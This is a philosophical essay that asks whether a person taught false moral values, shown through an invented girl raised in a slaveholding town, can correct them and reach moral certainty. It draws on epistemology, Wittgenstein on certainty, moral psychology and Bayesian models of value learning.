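# Can moral learning that starts from corrupted values reach moral certainty?

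## An agent taught that "A is good": the question and its terms

Moral learning is the process by which a person comes to hold, change or give up views about right and wrong. It begins early and at first relies almost entirely on trust, because a child has little to check against what parents, teachers and neighbors say is good. Some children grow up among people whose moral views are badly wrong, and they learn those views in the same way, and just as sincerely, as other children learn true ones. Philosophers who work on ethics and epistemology (the study of knowledge) have asked whether such a person can reach moral knowledge, and whether she could ever be certain of what she found, in any of the several senses of "certain".

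The novelist Mark Twain was a child of this kind, raised in the slaveholding town of Hannibal, Missouri. In an autobiographical passage included in the University of Virginia's *I Was Drowned Nine Times Before I Learned to Swim*, he recalled that as a schoolboy he "had no aversion to slavery". He heard nobody speak against it, and the local papers printed nothing against it. Preachers taught that God approved of it and read out Bible texts to settle the matter. If the enslaved people around him hated slavery, he wrote, they had the sense to keep quiet. The Mark Twain Project's *My Autobiography [Random Extracts from It]* dates the manuscript to 1897–98, about half a century after the events, so it is probably better evidence of what the town taught than of what he felt as a boy.

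### Mara and her three values

An invented case is easier to vary than a real one. Mara grows up in a town much like Twain's, and her elders teach her three values:

- V1: returning runaway slaves is good.
- V2: relieving pain is good.
- V3: what the elders call good is good.

Mara believes all three. V1 is false, and V2 is at least roughly true. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, started from a similar assumption. By a bad morality he meant one whose principles he deeply disapproved of, and he admitted that he could not prove his own to be better. He counted on his readers to agree with him about slavery and genocide, which seems enough to get started. Bennett also pointed out that nobody can coherently call a principle bad while still accepting it. Mara therefore can't look over her values and see that V1 is the bad one. At most she can suspect, as anyone can, that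 some of her values would not survive improvement.

V1 and V2 conflict as soon as Mara sees what happens to a runaway whom the slave catchers bring back, and that conflict gives her a starting point for moral learning. She has no such conflict in the hard version of the case, where the elders teach her a V2 that covers only relieving her own people's pain and leaves out the pain of slaves.

People have held values of this restricted sort. Bennett presented Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as a man who felt sympathy for his victims but overrode it for the sake of evil principles. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton points out that slightly earlier in the 1943 speech Bennett quoted, Himmler limited decency to "those of our own blood" and went on to call it a crime to worry about anyone else. Bennett had also read Himmler's stomach pains as a sign of inner conflict, but Himmler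 was already complaining of them in 1928, long before the killing. Holton seems to have the stronger case that Himmler's sympathy was limited to his own group, since his main evidence comes from the same speech Bennett relied on.

### Levels of value and kinds of corruption

A low-level value is a taught evaluation of a particular kind of act or thing, of the form "A is good". V1 and V2 are low-level values. A higher-level value is a principle or standard that a person uses to judge low-level values, including standards about whom to trust. V3 has the same grammatical form as the others, but it is a higher-level value because Mara uses it to decide what may replace A.

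The difference lies in how the value is used, not in how general it is. Knight's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes John Rawls on the related point that people have considered judgments (his term for confident, stable judgments made calmly and without a personal stake) at every level of generality, from single cases up to first principles. V2 is much broader than V1, but it is still a low-level value while Mara uses it only to pick out good acts. It becomes a standard once she starts judging every other value by whether acting on that value causes pain.

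A corrupted environment is an upbringing that teaches false values, teaches bad standards for judging values, or hides the evidence against them. V1 is a false value. V3 is a bad standard, but only because of who the elders are; it would serve a child fairly well in a town with wise elders. The elders presumably say it is good to listen to the elders, so V3 meets its own standard, and Mara will still accept it after taking her doubts about it to them. Neither V1 nor V3 illustrates hidden evidence, but Twain's Hannibal does, since the people there who knew most about slavery could not safely talk about it to a white boy.

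Hidden evidence and bad standards call for different remedies. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen 2018) makes this argument about communities in general. In what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, members do not hear certain voices because the community has left them out. In an echo chamber, members may hear those voices but have learned to distrust everyone outside. Exposure to the missing voices can burst a bubble, but it may do harm in an echo chamber. Suppose that Mara's elders warn her that people across the river will call slavery a sin out of envy. When a stranger then calls slavery a sin, the elders' prediction has come true, and Mara has some reason to trust them more. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential preemption. V3 alone is not an echo chamber, because it gives the elders authority without discrediting outsiders, but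 adding this warning would bring it close to one.

Mara need not be lazy or stupid for any of this to happen. Nguyen describes a teenager from an echo chamber who looks for new sources, investigates them and weighs what they say against everything she already believes, and who goes further wrong by doing so. His examples are mostly factual, such as climate change and vaccines, so applying his account to morality extends it. The problem may be worse in morality. Someone who grew up distrusting doctors can at least watch which patients recover, but Nguyen suggests in a footnote that morality could be a domain in which no empirical test can show who the real experts are.

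### Rest, agreement and truth

If Mara does begin to revise her values, her views may converge in three senses, each of which can happen without the others. They may converge to rest, when she reaches a view that further reflection no longer changes. They may converge to agreement, when she comes to share the view of other people, or to truth, when she reaches the correct view.

In the first case, rest, Mara sees the slave catchers bring back a woman with a baby and decides that returning runaways is good unless they have small children with them. This view satisfies her until she dies. It is false, and nobody else holds it. The elders find it soft, and the runaways find it monstrous. Such an outcome is plausible. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they fit, and Knight reports that even defenders of the method allow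 that careful people may reach different and conflicting equilibria.

To see agreement alone, suppose the whole town lives by V3 and the elders keep changing their minds about runaways. One year they call it good to return them to their owners, the next year to sell them down the river, and the year after that to set them to work on the town's roads. The townspeople agree with each other every year, but their view never settles and is always wrong. To them, this agreement can look like strong evidence. Nguyen uses an example from Wittgenstein to explain why it is weak. Someone who reads many copies of the same newspaper gains no new reason to believe the headline from each extra copy. Likewise, if forty neighbors repeat to Mara what the elders told them, she has no more evidence than if she had heard it once from the elders.

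An agent can also reach a true moral belief that nobody around her shares and that she soon loses. Mara spends an evening talking to a runaway hiding in a barn and becomes convinced, correctly, that returning her would be wrong. Nobody else in the town agrees, and by Sunday, after the sermon, Mara no longer believes it.

### Being right and knowing it

A person can even do the right thing without any true belief about it. The standard example is Huckleberry Finn, who in Twain's novel is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck becomes convinced that he ought to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it, but when he meets two slave hunters, he finds himself lying to protect Jim. On Bennett's reading, Huck's feelings override his conscience, even though all the arguments he considers support turning Jim in. Huck concludes that he is weak and wicked, and then resolves to stop bothering about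 right and wrong. It never occurs to him that a person cannot be owned, so in Mara's terms he breaks V1 while still believing it.

Holton thinks that this underestimates Huck. Twain described the scene in 1895 as a collision between a sound heart and "a deformed conscience", and on Holton's reading Huck already recognizes the pull toward Jim as a moral one. Holton also cites Twain's memory of seeing, at ten, a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at his head. The boy knew that the man had a right to do it, but it seemed "somehow wrong", though he could not have said why. If Holton is right, a child in Mara's position may already have the beginnings of a moral judgment against what she has learned. On Bennett's view she has only a feeling, although he thought that feelings can and should put pressure on principles. We can't settle this disagreement from a novel. Twain's recollection,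 written down decades later, is modest support for Holton, but it comes from a real childhood in a town like Mara's.

A true belief is a further step, but it still falls short of knowledge. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan (2020) assumes, as many epistemologists do, that a person knows something only if she is justified in believing it, which means roughly that she believes as she epistemically ought to. Srinivasan's examples of knowledge are beliefs that are true "nonluckily", meaning that the believer has a dependable way of getting the matter right.

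The following correction fails this condition. A new elder arrives in Mara's town, quarrels with the slave catchers over a fee, and out of spite declares that returning runaways is wicked. Mara applies V3 and drops V1. Her new belief is true, but if the slave catchers had paid the elder, the same method would have left her with V1, and if they pay him next year, it will lead her back to V1. Her new belief does not depend on what makes returning runaways wrong, so she does not know that it is wrong. V2 is the obvious value to use in correcting V1, but it has a similar weakness. Mara took it on the word of the same elders who taught her V1. V2 is true, but if their word is all she has for it, she is lucky to be right about pain as well. She would need an independent check on V2, meaning evidence about the value that does not depend on the upbringing that taught it.

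Philosophers disagree about whether Mara was justified in believing V1 to begin with. Srinivasan discusses Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband beats her and who believes that she deserves it. Her parents, elders and friends all agree, she has never heard a contrary opinion, and she has thought the matter through. Srinivasan concludes that Radha has an excuse for her belief but no justification, because a patriarchal illusion cuts her off from the moral facts. This view is externalist because it holds that justification depends partly on things outside the believer's mind, such as whether her way of forming beliefs is reliable. Internalists hold that justification depends only on the believer's own mental states, and they find it harder to deny that Radha believes as she should, given her evidence. Pettigrew (2021) responds to Srinivasan from the internalist side in *Radical epistemology,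 structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*.

V1 is false, so Mara does not know it on either view. The dispute matters more for her corrections. Another of Srinivasan's characters, Nour, leaves a dinner sure that her host is racist. She cannot say what made her think so, but she has picked up real cues, and Srinivasan counts this as knowledge. By that standard, the ten-year-old Twain may have known that the killing was wrong, provided that his reaction came from a reliable sensitivity to such things. The internalist Laurence BonJour would have objected. He described a clairvoyant whose beliefs are reliably true but who has no evidence for them, and he called such beliefs irrational because, from the clairvoyant's own perspective, they are no better than hunches. This objection has some force in Mara's case, since her conviction that runaways belong to their owners may well feel to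 her exactly like Nour's conviction about her host.

### What would make V1 false

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes a value false. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or values, so V1 would still be false even if everyone accepted it. Constructivists hold that moral truths are those that follow from the standpoint of agents who value things. A constructivist who calls V1 false must therefore show that it fails from some such standpoint, whether Mara's own or one that all agents share. Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or society. V1 could then be true by the standards of Mara's town and false by the standards of people across the river, which makes it less clear why a change in Mara's view should count as a correction.

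### Where a correction could come from

One candidate is coherence. Mara notices that V1 and V2 clash and adjusts her values until they fit. She can do this by giving up V1, but she can also narrow V2 to her own people, in which case she reasons her way into the hard version of the case.

Experience is another, and Bennett's example is the English poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became a virtual pacifist because of what he saw there. Bennett conceded that he could not document the change in detail. Experience can also change a person less than one might hope. Twain remembered complaining to his mother about the constant singing of Sandy, an enslaved boy whom the family had hired from owners who had taken him from his own family in Maryland. She answered, in tears, that when Sandy sang he was not remembering, and that he would never see his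 mother again. Twain wrote that the noise no longer troubled him after that, but he did not say that he thought any differently about slavery.

Other people may succeed where reflection and experience do not. Nguyen tells the story of Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed his child to lead the movement. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black came to trust Stevenson and, over several years, abandoned all of the movement's beliefs. For Mara, the person in Stevenson's role would have to be a runaway or a visitor from across the river, and V3 gives her no reason to believe either of them about what is good.

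## What moral certainty could mean

If a stranger asked Mara whether she was certain of V1, that returning runaway slaves is good, she would say yes and wonder why anyone would ask. She could mean several things by this, and whether she is correct depends on which one she means.

### Felt, epistemic and practical certainty

Felt certainty is the absence of doubt about something. Mara has it about V1. She could have it whether or not V1 was true, and whether or not she had good evidence for it. People can also lack it about things they know, like a nervous student who gives the right answer but doubts it.

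Epistemic certainty is far more demanding, because it requires evidence that leaves no possibility of error. Mara can't have this about V1, because V1 is false. Perhaps no moral belief meets the standard. One of the better candidates is the philosopher Renford Bambrough's example, described in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is* (Pleasants, 2015), that a child about to undergo painful surgery should have an anesthetic. Bambrough held that we know this to be certainly true, and it is hard to think of a serious argument against him. But Mara has never heard a serious argument against V1 either, so the lack of one does not make error impossible. Epistemic certainty would presumably require a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of exactly 1, and finite evidence does not normally raise a lower credence to 1.

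In its older sense, "moral certainty" means practical certainty, which is certainty good enough to act on. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), René Descartes called things morally certain if they are certain enough for the conduct of life, even though God could have made them otherwise. The French edition added the example of people who have never been to Rome but don't doubt that it is a city in Italy, although everyone who told them so might have deceived them.

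The phrase "moral certainty" became prominent in law in the seventeenth century, according to the encyclopedia entry *Moral certainty* (Hermann, 2018). The entry quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "a degree of probability so great as to admit of no reasonable doubt". In 1850 Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts told jurors that the criminal standard of proof required them to be convinced "to a moral certainty" that the charge was true.

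Mara's position looks much like that of Descartes's believers in Rome, since everyone she knows has told her V1. But the merchants, pilgrims and soldiers who report on Rome made the trip separately, whereas Mara's neighbors all got V1 from the elders. Someone who is wrong about Rome might waste a journey, but if Mara is wrong about V1, she helps send a person back into slavery, so she should want much more evidence before acting. Her neighbors would say she has plenty, because doubts that would count as reasonable across the river never come up in their town. She is certain enough to act in the sense that she will act without hesitating, which adds very little to saying that she feels certain.

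### Certainties that nobody argues for

A newer sense comes from *On Certainty*, a set of late notes by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The notes discuss things that people ordinarily never question, such as that they have hands or that the earth existed long before they were born. Wittgenstein declined to call these things knowledge because nobody can support them with anything more certain. He compared them to the hinges of a door, because they must stay in place for people to doubt and check other things. Moyal-Sharrock, one of his interpreters, argues that such certainties are ways of acting rather than propositions that people have considered and accepted. This kind of certainty, called basic certainty, shows in what people do and is beyond both doubt and justification.

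Pleasants applies the idea to morality, which Wittgenstein did not do. His main example is that it is very wrong to kill an innocent and non-threatening person, unless special circumstances excuse or justify it. He claims that nobody can sensibly assert, explain, justify, question or deny this on their own behalf, except as a philosophical exercise. To test the claim, he suggests imagining someone who announces during an ordinary conversation that it's wrong to kill people. The listeners would worry about why the person had said it more than they would agree or disagree.

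Philosophers have nevertheless tried to explain what makes killing wrong. One explanation is that the victim loses a valuable future, and another is that the victim suffers a universal and irreversible disability. Pleasants accepts that killing does these things. But audiences tend to laugh when he reads them such explanations, and he takes their laughter to show that he has disturbed a basic certainty. This is weak evidence, since people also laugh at stilted phrasing.

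V1 resembles a basic certainty because Mara never thinks to doubt it. But people don't argue for basic certainties, such as that they have hands, and the preachers in Twain's Hannibal read out Bible texts to defend slavery. The adults knew that others attacked their position, even if a child in the pews took it for granted. Pleasants would not count V1 as basic in any case. He thinks that the basic moral certainties concern killing and the unwarranted infliction of pain, and that people acquire exceptions to them from their society. V2, that relieving pain is good, comes much closer to being basic.

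If he is right, Mara has more support for V2 than the elders' word. Pleasants compares basic moral certainty to an innate disposition. He declines to say whether it comes from biology or from living in any human society, but in either case the elders would not be its only source.

Julia Hermann gives upbringing a larger role. In *On Moral Certainty, Justification and Practice* (2015), she ties moral certainty to moral competence, so that it is the certainty of a person who is good at being moral. Her encyclopedia entry uses Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. A competent person has no reason to doubt that she must wade in, and any reason she gave would be less certain than the conclusion it was meant to support. In *Learning to be moral*, Hermann argues that this competence is mainly a kind of know-how, which people develop by growing up in an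 environment that enables the necessary rational and emotional capacities. Moral certainty then shows in how people act and feel. Manhire (2022), in *Unravelling Moral Certainty*, quotes her example of people who are upset to discover that a parent has lied to them, and of the parent who hurries to justify the lie or to redescribe it as merely keeping quiet.

### When the upbringing is corrupt

Mara's certainty about V1 shows in her conduct in the same way. If she fails to report a runaway, she feels ashamed, as Huck did. Her neighbors make excuses when they fail to report one.

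Hermann could reply that Mara's environment did not enable moral competence, and therefore that her certainty about V1 is not moral certainty. This seems correct, but it doesn't help Mara. To find out whether her certainty is the competent kind, she would first have to know that her upbringing was good, and she can't learn that from being certain. Wittgenstein wrote that what stands fast for a child is not intrinsically obvious but "held fast by what lies around it" (quoted in TheCollector's *Wittgenstein on Certainty*). In Mara's case, V1 is held fast by the sermons, the newspapers and the silence of the people who know better.

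In 2013 the philosopher Stefan Rummens raised a similar problem for Pleasants, which Manhire sets out in detail. Rummens argued that an answer to the moral skeptic must rule out any rival moral outlook from which someone could challenge our certainties, and that history contains many such outlooks. His examples were Mayan human sacrifice, which an elaborate religion supported, and the mass killings that Nazi Germany justified with racist ideology. He also pointed to a difference between moral and empirical certainty. A murderer can believe that killing is wrong and still kill, but nobody who believes that humans have no wings can jump out of a window and fly. Finally, he complained that Pleasants never properly explains why the wrongness of killing is beyond doubt.

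Pleasants answers the case of the murderer well. Moral certainty concerns what people should not do, not what they cannot do, and a murderer who feels guilty has plainly not lost it. Hermann adds that to act against the certainty, someone would have to commit murder in the conviction that it was right, or at least not wrong. But Mara returns runaways in the conviction that it is good, so her case fits Hermann's description with returning runaways in place of murder. Hermann's answer therefore deals with the guilty murderer but does not resolve the problem Rummens raised about the sincere wrongdoer.

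In reply to the historical examples, Pleasants argues that the citizens of Nazi Germany remained certain that killing people is wrong, but learned not to apply that certainty to whole groups, whom they reclassified as dangerous non-persons. As evidence he cites the visceral reactions of Himmler and Adolf Eichmann when they witnessed mass killings they believed fully justified. He treats slavery similarly, citing historians who report that people in slaveholding societies could see how badly slaves suffered and still thought the institution just, or at least not unjust. He compares this to how people now respond to strangers dying of hunger: they feel real compassion, regret that nothing can be done, and change the subject.

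This is psychologically plausible and describes Mara well. She could be certain that pain is bad, feel sorry for the woman the slave catchers bring back, and go home without helping her. But if her certainty can survive any number of exceptions, she can't use it to work out whose pain it covers. That is what she gets wrong in the hard version of her case, where the elders teach a V2 that leaves out the pain of slaves.

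Manhire suggests that Pleasants could answer Rummens's last complaint by saying that the wrongness of killing is a candidate for basic certainty precisely because nobody can explain why it is beyond doubt. But Mara's elders could defend V1 in the same way.

A more recent dispute concerns children born into the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, and raised to fight government troops. José María Ariso claims that these children lacked the concepts of moral right and wrong, and he concludes that the wrongness of killing is certain only in some communities. Deininger and Grimm, in *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning*, report two replies. Samuel Laves says that the children distinguished enemies from other people and so recognized that killing innocents is wrong. Enrico Galli says that they either violated a certainty they had or, if they lacked it, did not share our form of life. These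 replies preserve the claim that the certainty is universal, but they leave it unclear what sort of community would be a counterexample.

Deininger and Grimm think that both sides ask too much of statements like "killing is wrong". They argue that any statement with moral content can be intelligibly doubted. The philosopher Cora Diamond had proposed "slavery is unjust and insupportable" as a statement that cannot even be coherently denied. Deininger and Grimm answer that the American defenders of slavery in the 1830s held a heinous but intelligible view, and that the injustice of slavery became certain only through a long history of debate. For them, strict bedrock consists of rules without content, such as the rule that equals are to be treated equally. Mara's elders could accept this rule without freeing anyone, since they would deny that slaves are their equals. This kind of certainty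 survives every objection, but it has too little content to correct V1.

Even a basic certainty need not be permanent. Hermann argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Moral Certainty* that new technologies, such as robots that care for the elderly, can unsettle things that used to stand fast for competent people. It is less clear whether argument can do the same. Wittgenstein imagined the philosopher G. E. Moore meeting a king who believes the earth began when he was born, and he seems to have thought that Moore could not reason the king out of it. Gomułka discusses the moral version of this case in *Wittgenstein's On certainty and rational argumentation* and argues that rational debate is possible between people who don't share such basic beliefs. If he is right, someone could in principle argue with Mara even if V1 is basic for her.

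### Conviction under pressure

Psychologists have studied something close to felt certainty, which they call "moral conviction". A person holds an attitude with moral conviction when she sees it as based on her beliefs about right and wrong. Moral conviction isn't quite the same as having no doubts, but the two often go together.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied how Americans reacted to *Gonzales v. Oregon*, a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court left states free to permit physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide was the strongest predictor of whether they found the ruling fair and accepted it, ahead of their earlier ratings of the Court's legitimacy. Opponents with strong convictions saw the ruling as unfair and non-binding, even if they had previously thought well of the Court, while supporters with strong convictions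 saw it as fair and binding. Both groups seem to have judged the Court by whether they agreed with its ruling.

Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues studied group pressure experimentally and found that people whose attitudes had a moral basis tended to push back against opposing group norms, where others might have conformed. Hornsey, Smith and Begg (2007) later found this pushback in what people said they intended to do, but not in what they did.

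Some of this stubbornness could have helped Mara after her evening in the barn, when her new belief lasted only until Sunday. But it would also protect V1 from the stranger across the river, and could even protect it from the elders. If an elder declared that returning runaways is wicked, Mara, with enough conviction, might decide that he had lost his mind. V3, her rule that what the elders call good is good, would then give way to V1. The studies measured how firmly people hold their values, and people can hold false values just as firmly.

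*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* discusses at length when a person should start to form convictions, by which it means opinions that she guards against change. Someone who guards every opinion can no longer learn anything from reflection, but without any convictions, her values may end up depending on the order in which she happened to meet the arguments. The essay concludes that neither extreme suits most people and that no moment for forming convictions is right for everyone. Mara is unlucky because she was guarding V1 long before she was old enough to make any decision about it.

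### Felt certainty as evidence

Feeling certain would be evidence for V1 if Mara were more likely to feel it when V1 is true than when V1 is false. She isn't, because the elders in her town would have taught her V1 either way, and she would have believed them. If they had taught her the opposite, she would now feel equally certain of that. Her feeling is therefore almost no evidence about runaways, though it is fairly good evidence of what the elders taught.

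This does not hold for every feeling of certainty. A nurse who feels sure that a patient is getting worse may well be right, because she has seen over the years which of her hunches came true. Mara has had no such feedback about V1. Keith Yoder and Jean Decety (2022) measured how well people's confidence separated their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and found that those who did worse tended to hold stronger moral convictions about political issues. This is only a correlation and does not show that any particular conviction is false, but it gives no support to the idea that the most convinced people are the most reliable.

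A moral feeling that goes against a person's upbringing may be better evidence than one that agrees with it. At ten, for example, Twain sensed that the killing of a slave was "somehow wrong." His teachers can't have taught him that directly, so the feeling needs another explanation. He may have been responding to what was wrong with the act. But people also feel strong, untaught aversions to strangers and unfamiliar food, and his feeling may have been a similar reaction.

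Mara has to start from what seems right to her, because she has nothing else to start from. But she can reason from V2 because it seems right to her, without treating the strength of that feeling as a further reason to believe it. The same caution applies if she gives up V1 and becomes certain that returning runaways is wicked, since her new certainty may feel exactly like the old one. She would be more likely to be right this time because of how she reached the new view, for instance by listening to the people V1 harms.

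### Acting without certainty

Mara doesn't need to be certain in any of these senses to act well. Suppose that she has begun to doubt V1 a little. She has a credence of 0.9 that it is true and 0.1 that returning a runaway is a grave wrong. The slave catchers ask her whether she has seen anyone. If V1 is true, keeping quiet wrongs the owner, and she gives that wrong a size of 1. If V1 is false, telling them wrongs the runaway far more seriously, and she gives that wrong a size of 50. She can then multiply each wrong by the credence that it would be one:

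- Keeping quiet: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Telling the slave catchers: 0.1 × 50 = 5

Mara should keep quiet because that has the smaller expected wrong, even though she still thinks V1 is very probably true. With wrongs of these sizes, she should keep quiet whenever her credence that returning runaways is wrong exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. Philosophers call the general rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Under a rival rule, people act on whichever moral view they find most probable, so Mara would turn the runaway in.

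It isn't obvious what these credences are about. A moral realist would say that Mara is uncertain about a moral fact. The *Rabbit Hole* essay, which expresses doubt about realism, suggests that people can instead be uncertain about what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. The arithmetic is the same either way.

The sizes are harder to defend. A corrupt upbringing can distort them as easily as it distorts credences. Huck believes that he will go to hell for helping Jim, and if Mara's elders persuade her that shielding a runaway is a sin of size 1,000, keeping quiet scores 900 and by the method she should talk. There is also no agreed scale for comparing a wrong according to the elders with a wrong according to the runaways. And if Mara has no doubt about V1, her credence in the alternative is 0, so the size of a wrong under that alternative makes no difference to the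 result.

If Mara has some doubt, she has a simpler reason to keep quiet tonight, one that doesn't depend on exact sizes. She can usually still go to the slave catchers later if she decides that V1 was true after all, but if she talks tonight and later decides that it was false, she probably can't get the runaway back.

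## How first values are learned, and what a bad upbringing can damage

How easily Mara could come to doubt V1 depends on how she learned it, and on how much of that learning her elders controlled.

### Reward, imitation and rules

The simplest way to learn a value is through reward. A small child does something, the adults smile or scold, and she becomes more or less likely to do it again. Psychologists often model this by moving the child's estimate of an act's value part of the way toward the reward she just received. If Mara's estimate starts at 0, a smile is worth 1, and she moves a fifth of the way each time, her estimate rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. She also copies what adults do, so she doesn't have to try everything herself. If the adults praise her at six for shouting when she sees a stranger in the cornfield, she becomes more likely to shout again, whoever the stranger was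 and whatever happened to him afterward.

Reward can't fully explain how Mara learned V1, because she applies it to runaways she has never seen. In *Rational Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2021) argues that parents teach most moral rules by stating them, and that only "a sadistic parent" would rely on reward and punishment instead. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, mostly agrees but thinks that reward still teaches the exceptions. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the cases where lying is fine. Children learn over time that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much. Mara could learn the exceptions to kindness in the same way. If nobody ever scolds her neighbors for how they treat slaves, she could learn that kindness doesn't extend to slaves without anyone telling her.

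Nichols's main idea is about how a child works out the scope of a rule from examples. He relies on the size principle. According to this principle, when several hypotheses fit the evidence and the smaller ones lie inside the larger ones, the smallest is the most probable. May explains it with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die was about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one, because a six-sided die lands below 6 five times in six and a ten-sided die only half the time.

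Psychologists already used this principle to explain how children learn words. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that it also explains some of the fine distinctions people draw about rules. For example, nearly every correction a child hears is about something somebody did, so she infers that the rule against stealing forbids her to steal but does not require her to stop others from stealing. Nichols explains rules that protect only one's own community in the same way.

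V2, that relieving pain is good, shows what this could do to Mara. Suppose that over several years her elders point out ten people who did good by relieving pain, that all ten helped one of the town's own people, and that half of the pain in the town is the pain of slaves. Each example had a one-half chance of involving one of the town's own people if V2 is wide and covers everyone, but was certain to involve one if V2 is narrow and covers only them. The ten examples together favor the narrow version by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024 to 1. Even if Mara began with a credence of 0.99 in the wide version, she would end with a credence of about 0.09.

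So a reasonable learner can end up in the hard version of the case without any elder telling her that the pain of slaves doesn't count. However, the calculation assumes that the elders drew their examples from everything they consider good. If Mara knew that they were only describing what went on in their own parlors, the absence of slaves from the examples would mean much less, but few children would think of that.

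Children can also learn from what adults don't say. People tend to assume that an act is permitted unless there is a rule against it, and Nichols thinks that children could learn this assumption from the way adults teach. An adult who wants a child to know what is forbidden will mention it, so whatever the adult leaves out is probably allowed. If nobody in town mentions any limit on what the slave catchers may do, Mara will reasonably conclude that there isn't one.

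Even disagreement may not help Mara. Nichols argues that children use disagreement to decide whether a claim is true everywhere or only relative to something. In May's example, an Australian child learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in movies call it a summer month. She sensibly concludes that both are right, each for their own hemisphere. While everyone Mara hears agrees about V1, this kind of learning leads her to treat it as true everywhere. When she hears that people across the river reject it, she may conclude that V1 is true here and false there. A relativist might agree with her, but the conclusion gives her no reason to stop helping the slave catchers at home.

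May's main objection to Nichols is that the child's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. This seems right, and it identifies Mara's error fairly precisely. She has reasoned well about what her town's rules are, but has mistaken them for morality.

### Learning whose welfare counts

There is also a mathematical model of how children learn whose welfare matters. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, began with an agent who cares only about her own welfare, and then added the welfare of other people, each with a weight:

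- Utility for agent i = (1 − γ) × i's own welfare + γ × the sum, over every other person j, of (α for j × j's welfare)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about other people at all, and α is how much she cares about one person in particular. Mara couldn't learn a separate α for everyone she will ever meet, so she builds each one from her relationship to that person:

- α for j = φ for j + the sum of her weights on each relationship that holds between her and j

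The relationships are kinship, membership in the same group, direct reciprocity (as between friends who help each other), indirect reciprocity (belonging to the same wider community of cooperators) and simply being a person. The term φ stands for any feeling about j that these relationships don't explain, such as love or hatred. If Mara puts all her weight on kin and group, she gives a slave an α of 0 unless she cares about that slave.

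A child can't see other people's weights, so she must infer them from what people do. An adult who gives up an afternoon to help a cousin but won't give up ten minutes for a stranger probably puts a lot of weight on kin and little on people in general. The simulated child uses Bayes' theorem to find the weights that best explain the choices she has seen, given what she expected beforehand. She also expects members of a group to have similar weights, so a few observations of one neighbor tell her something about the rest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learners saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by their own kin and group. They quickly learned their own group's values but remained quite unsure about the other group's.

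Mara could know all this about her neighbors without sharing their values. To explain how she comes to share them, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two "meta-values", which are higher-level values in the same sense as V3. In external alignment, Mara moves her weights toward those of the people she values. She starts with an attachment to a caregiver. As she takes on the caregiver's weights, she begins to value more people, and then moves some way toward their weights too. In internal alignment, she adjusts her weights to predict as closely as possible how much she actually cares about particular people, including her feelings for them.

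### Mara's town in the model

External alignment works much like V3, Mara's rule that what the elders call good is good, except that she follows the people she loves instead of her elders. She loves her parents, who give weight to kin and town, so she comes to do the same. That makes her value the neighbors, whose weights are nearly identical. She ends up with the narrow V2, and also with V1, since returning a runaway benefits a neighbor she gives weight to at the expense of a person she gives none.

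External alignment can only mix values that somebody already holds, and nobody in Mara's town holds impartial ones. A moral exemplar from outside could supply them. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced an impartial exemplar into a parochial society, values shifted within a generation, and they shifted further when the exemplar influenced 75 percent of the agents rather than 25 percent. The shift then stopped growing unless later generations kept learning from the exemplar, as they might through stories about a saint. A demagogue could narrow people's values in the same way.

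Internal alignment needs no exemplar, and a simplified calculation shows how it might work after Mara's evening in the barn. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.8 to membership in her town and 0.1 to being a person, ignoring other relationships. A neighbor then counts for 0.9 and a slave for 0.1. She knows of ten slaves. After talking to one of them all evening, she has an attachment worth 0.6, so this woman now counts for 0.7. Mara's two weights give every slave the same value, so they cannot produce 0.7 for one and 0.1 for the other nine. The best fit, which minimizes the squared errors, raises the weight on being a person to 0.16, the average for the ten slaves, and lowers the weight on the town to 0.74, so neighbors still count for 0.9. Mara now cares slightly more about the nine slaves she did not talk to. If the attachment lasts, she can repeat the adjustment and the weight on being a person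 will keep rising. If it is gone by Sunday, external alignment will pull her back toward her neighbors.

The speed of change over generations depended on how many of these attachments formed, and between whom. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first let some agents in each generation form an attachment to someone chosen at random. When 5 percent of agents did this, hardly anything changed. At 15 percent, the society shifted completely to impartial values, but only after many generations. At 25 percent, impartial values dominated after three generations. The researchers then made attachments more likely between agents who interacted more, mostly members of the same group. The shift then took around ten generations, even at 25 percent. When they switched internal alignment off, there was little or no change, whatever percentage of agents formed attachments.

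They also propose a "moral ratchet effect". In a simulation that included only positive feelings, a society that started out impartial did not become parochial when its members formed attachments within their own groups, because an impartial view already values those people. But in their simulations of single agents, hatred of one person was enough to narrow an impartial outlook. In a town that had begun to change, one often-repeated story about a runaway who killed a farmer might undo much of the progress.

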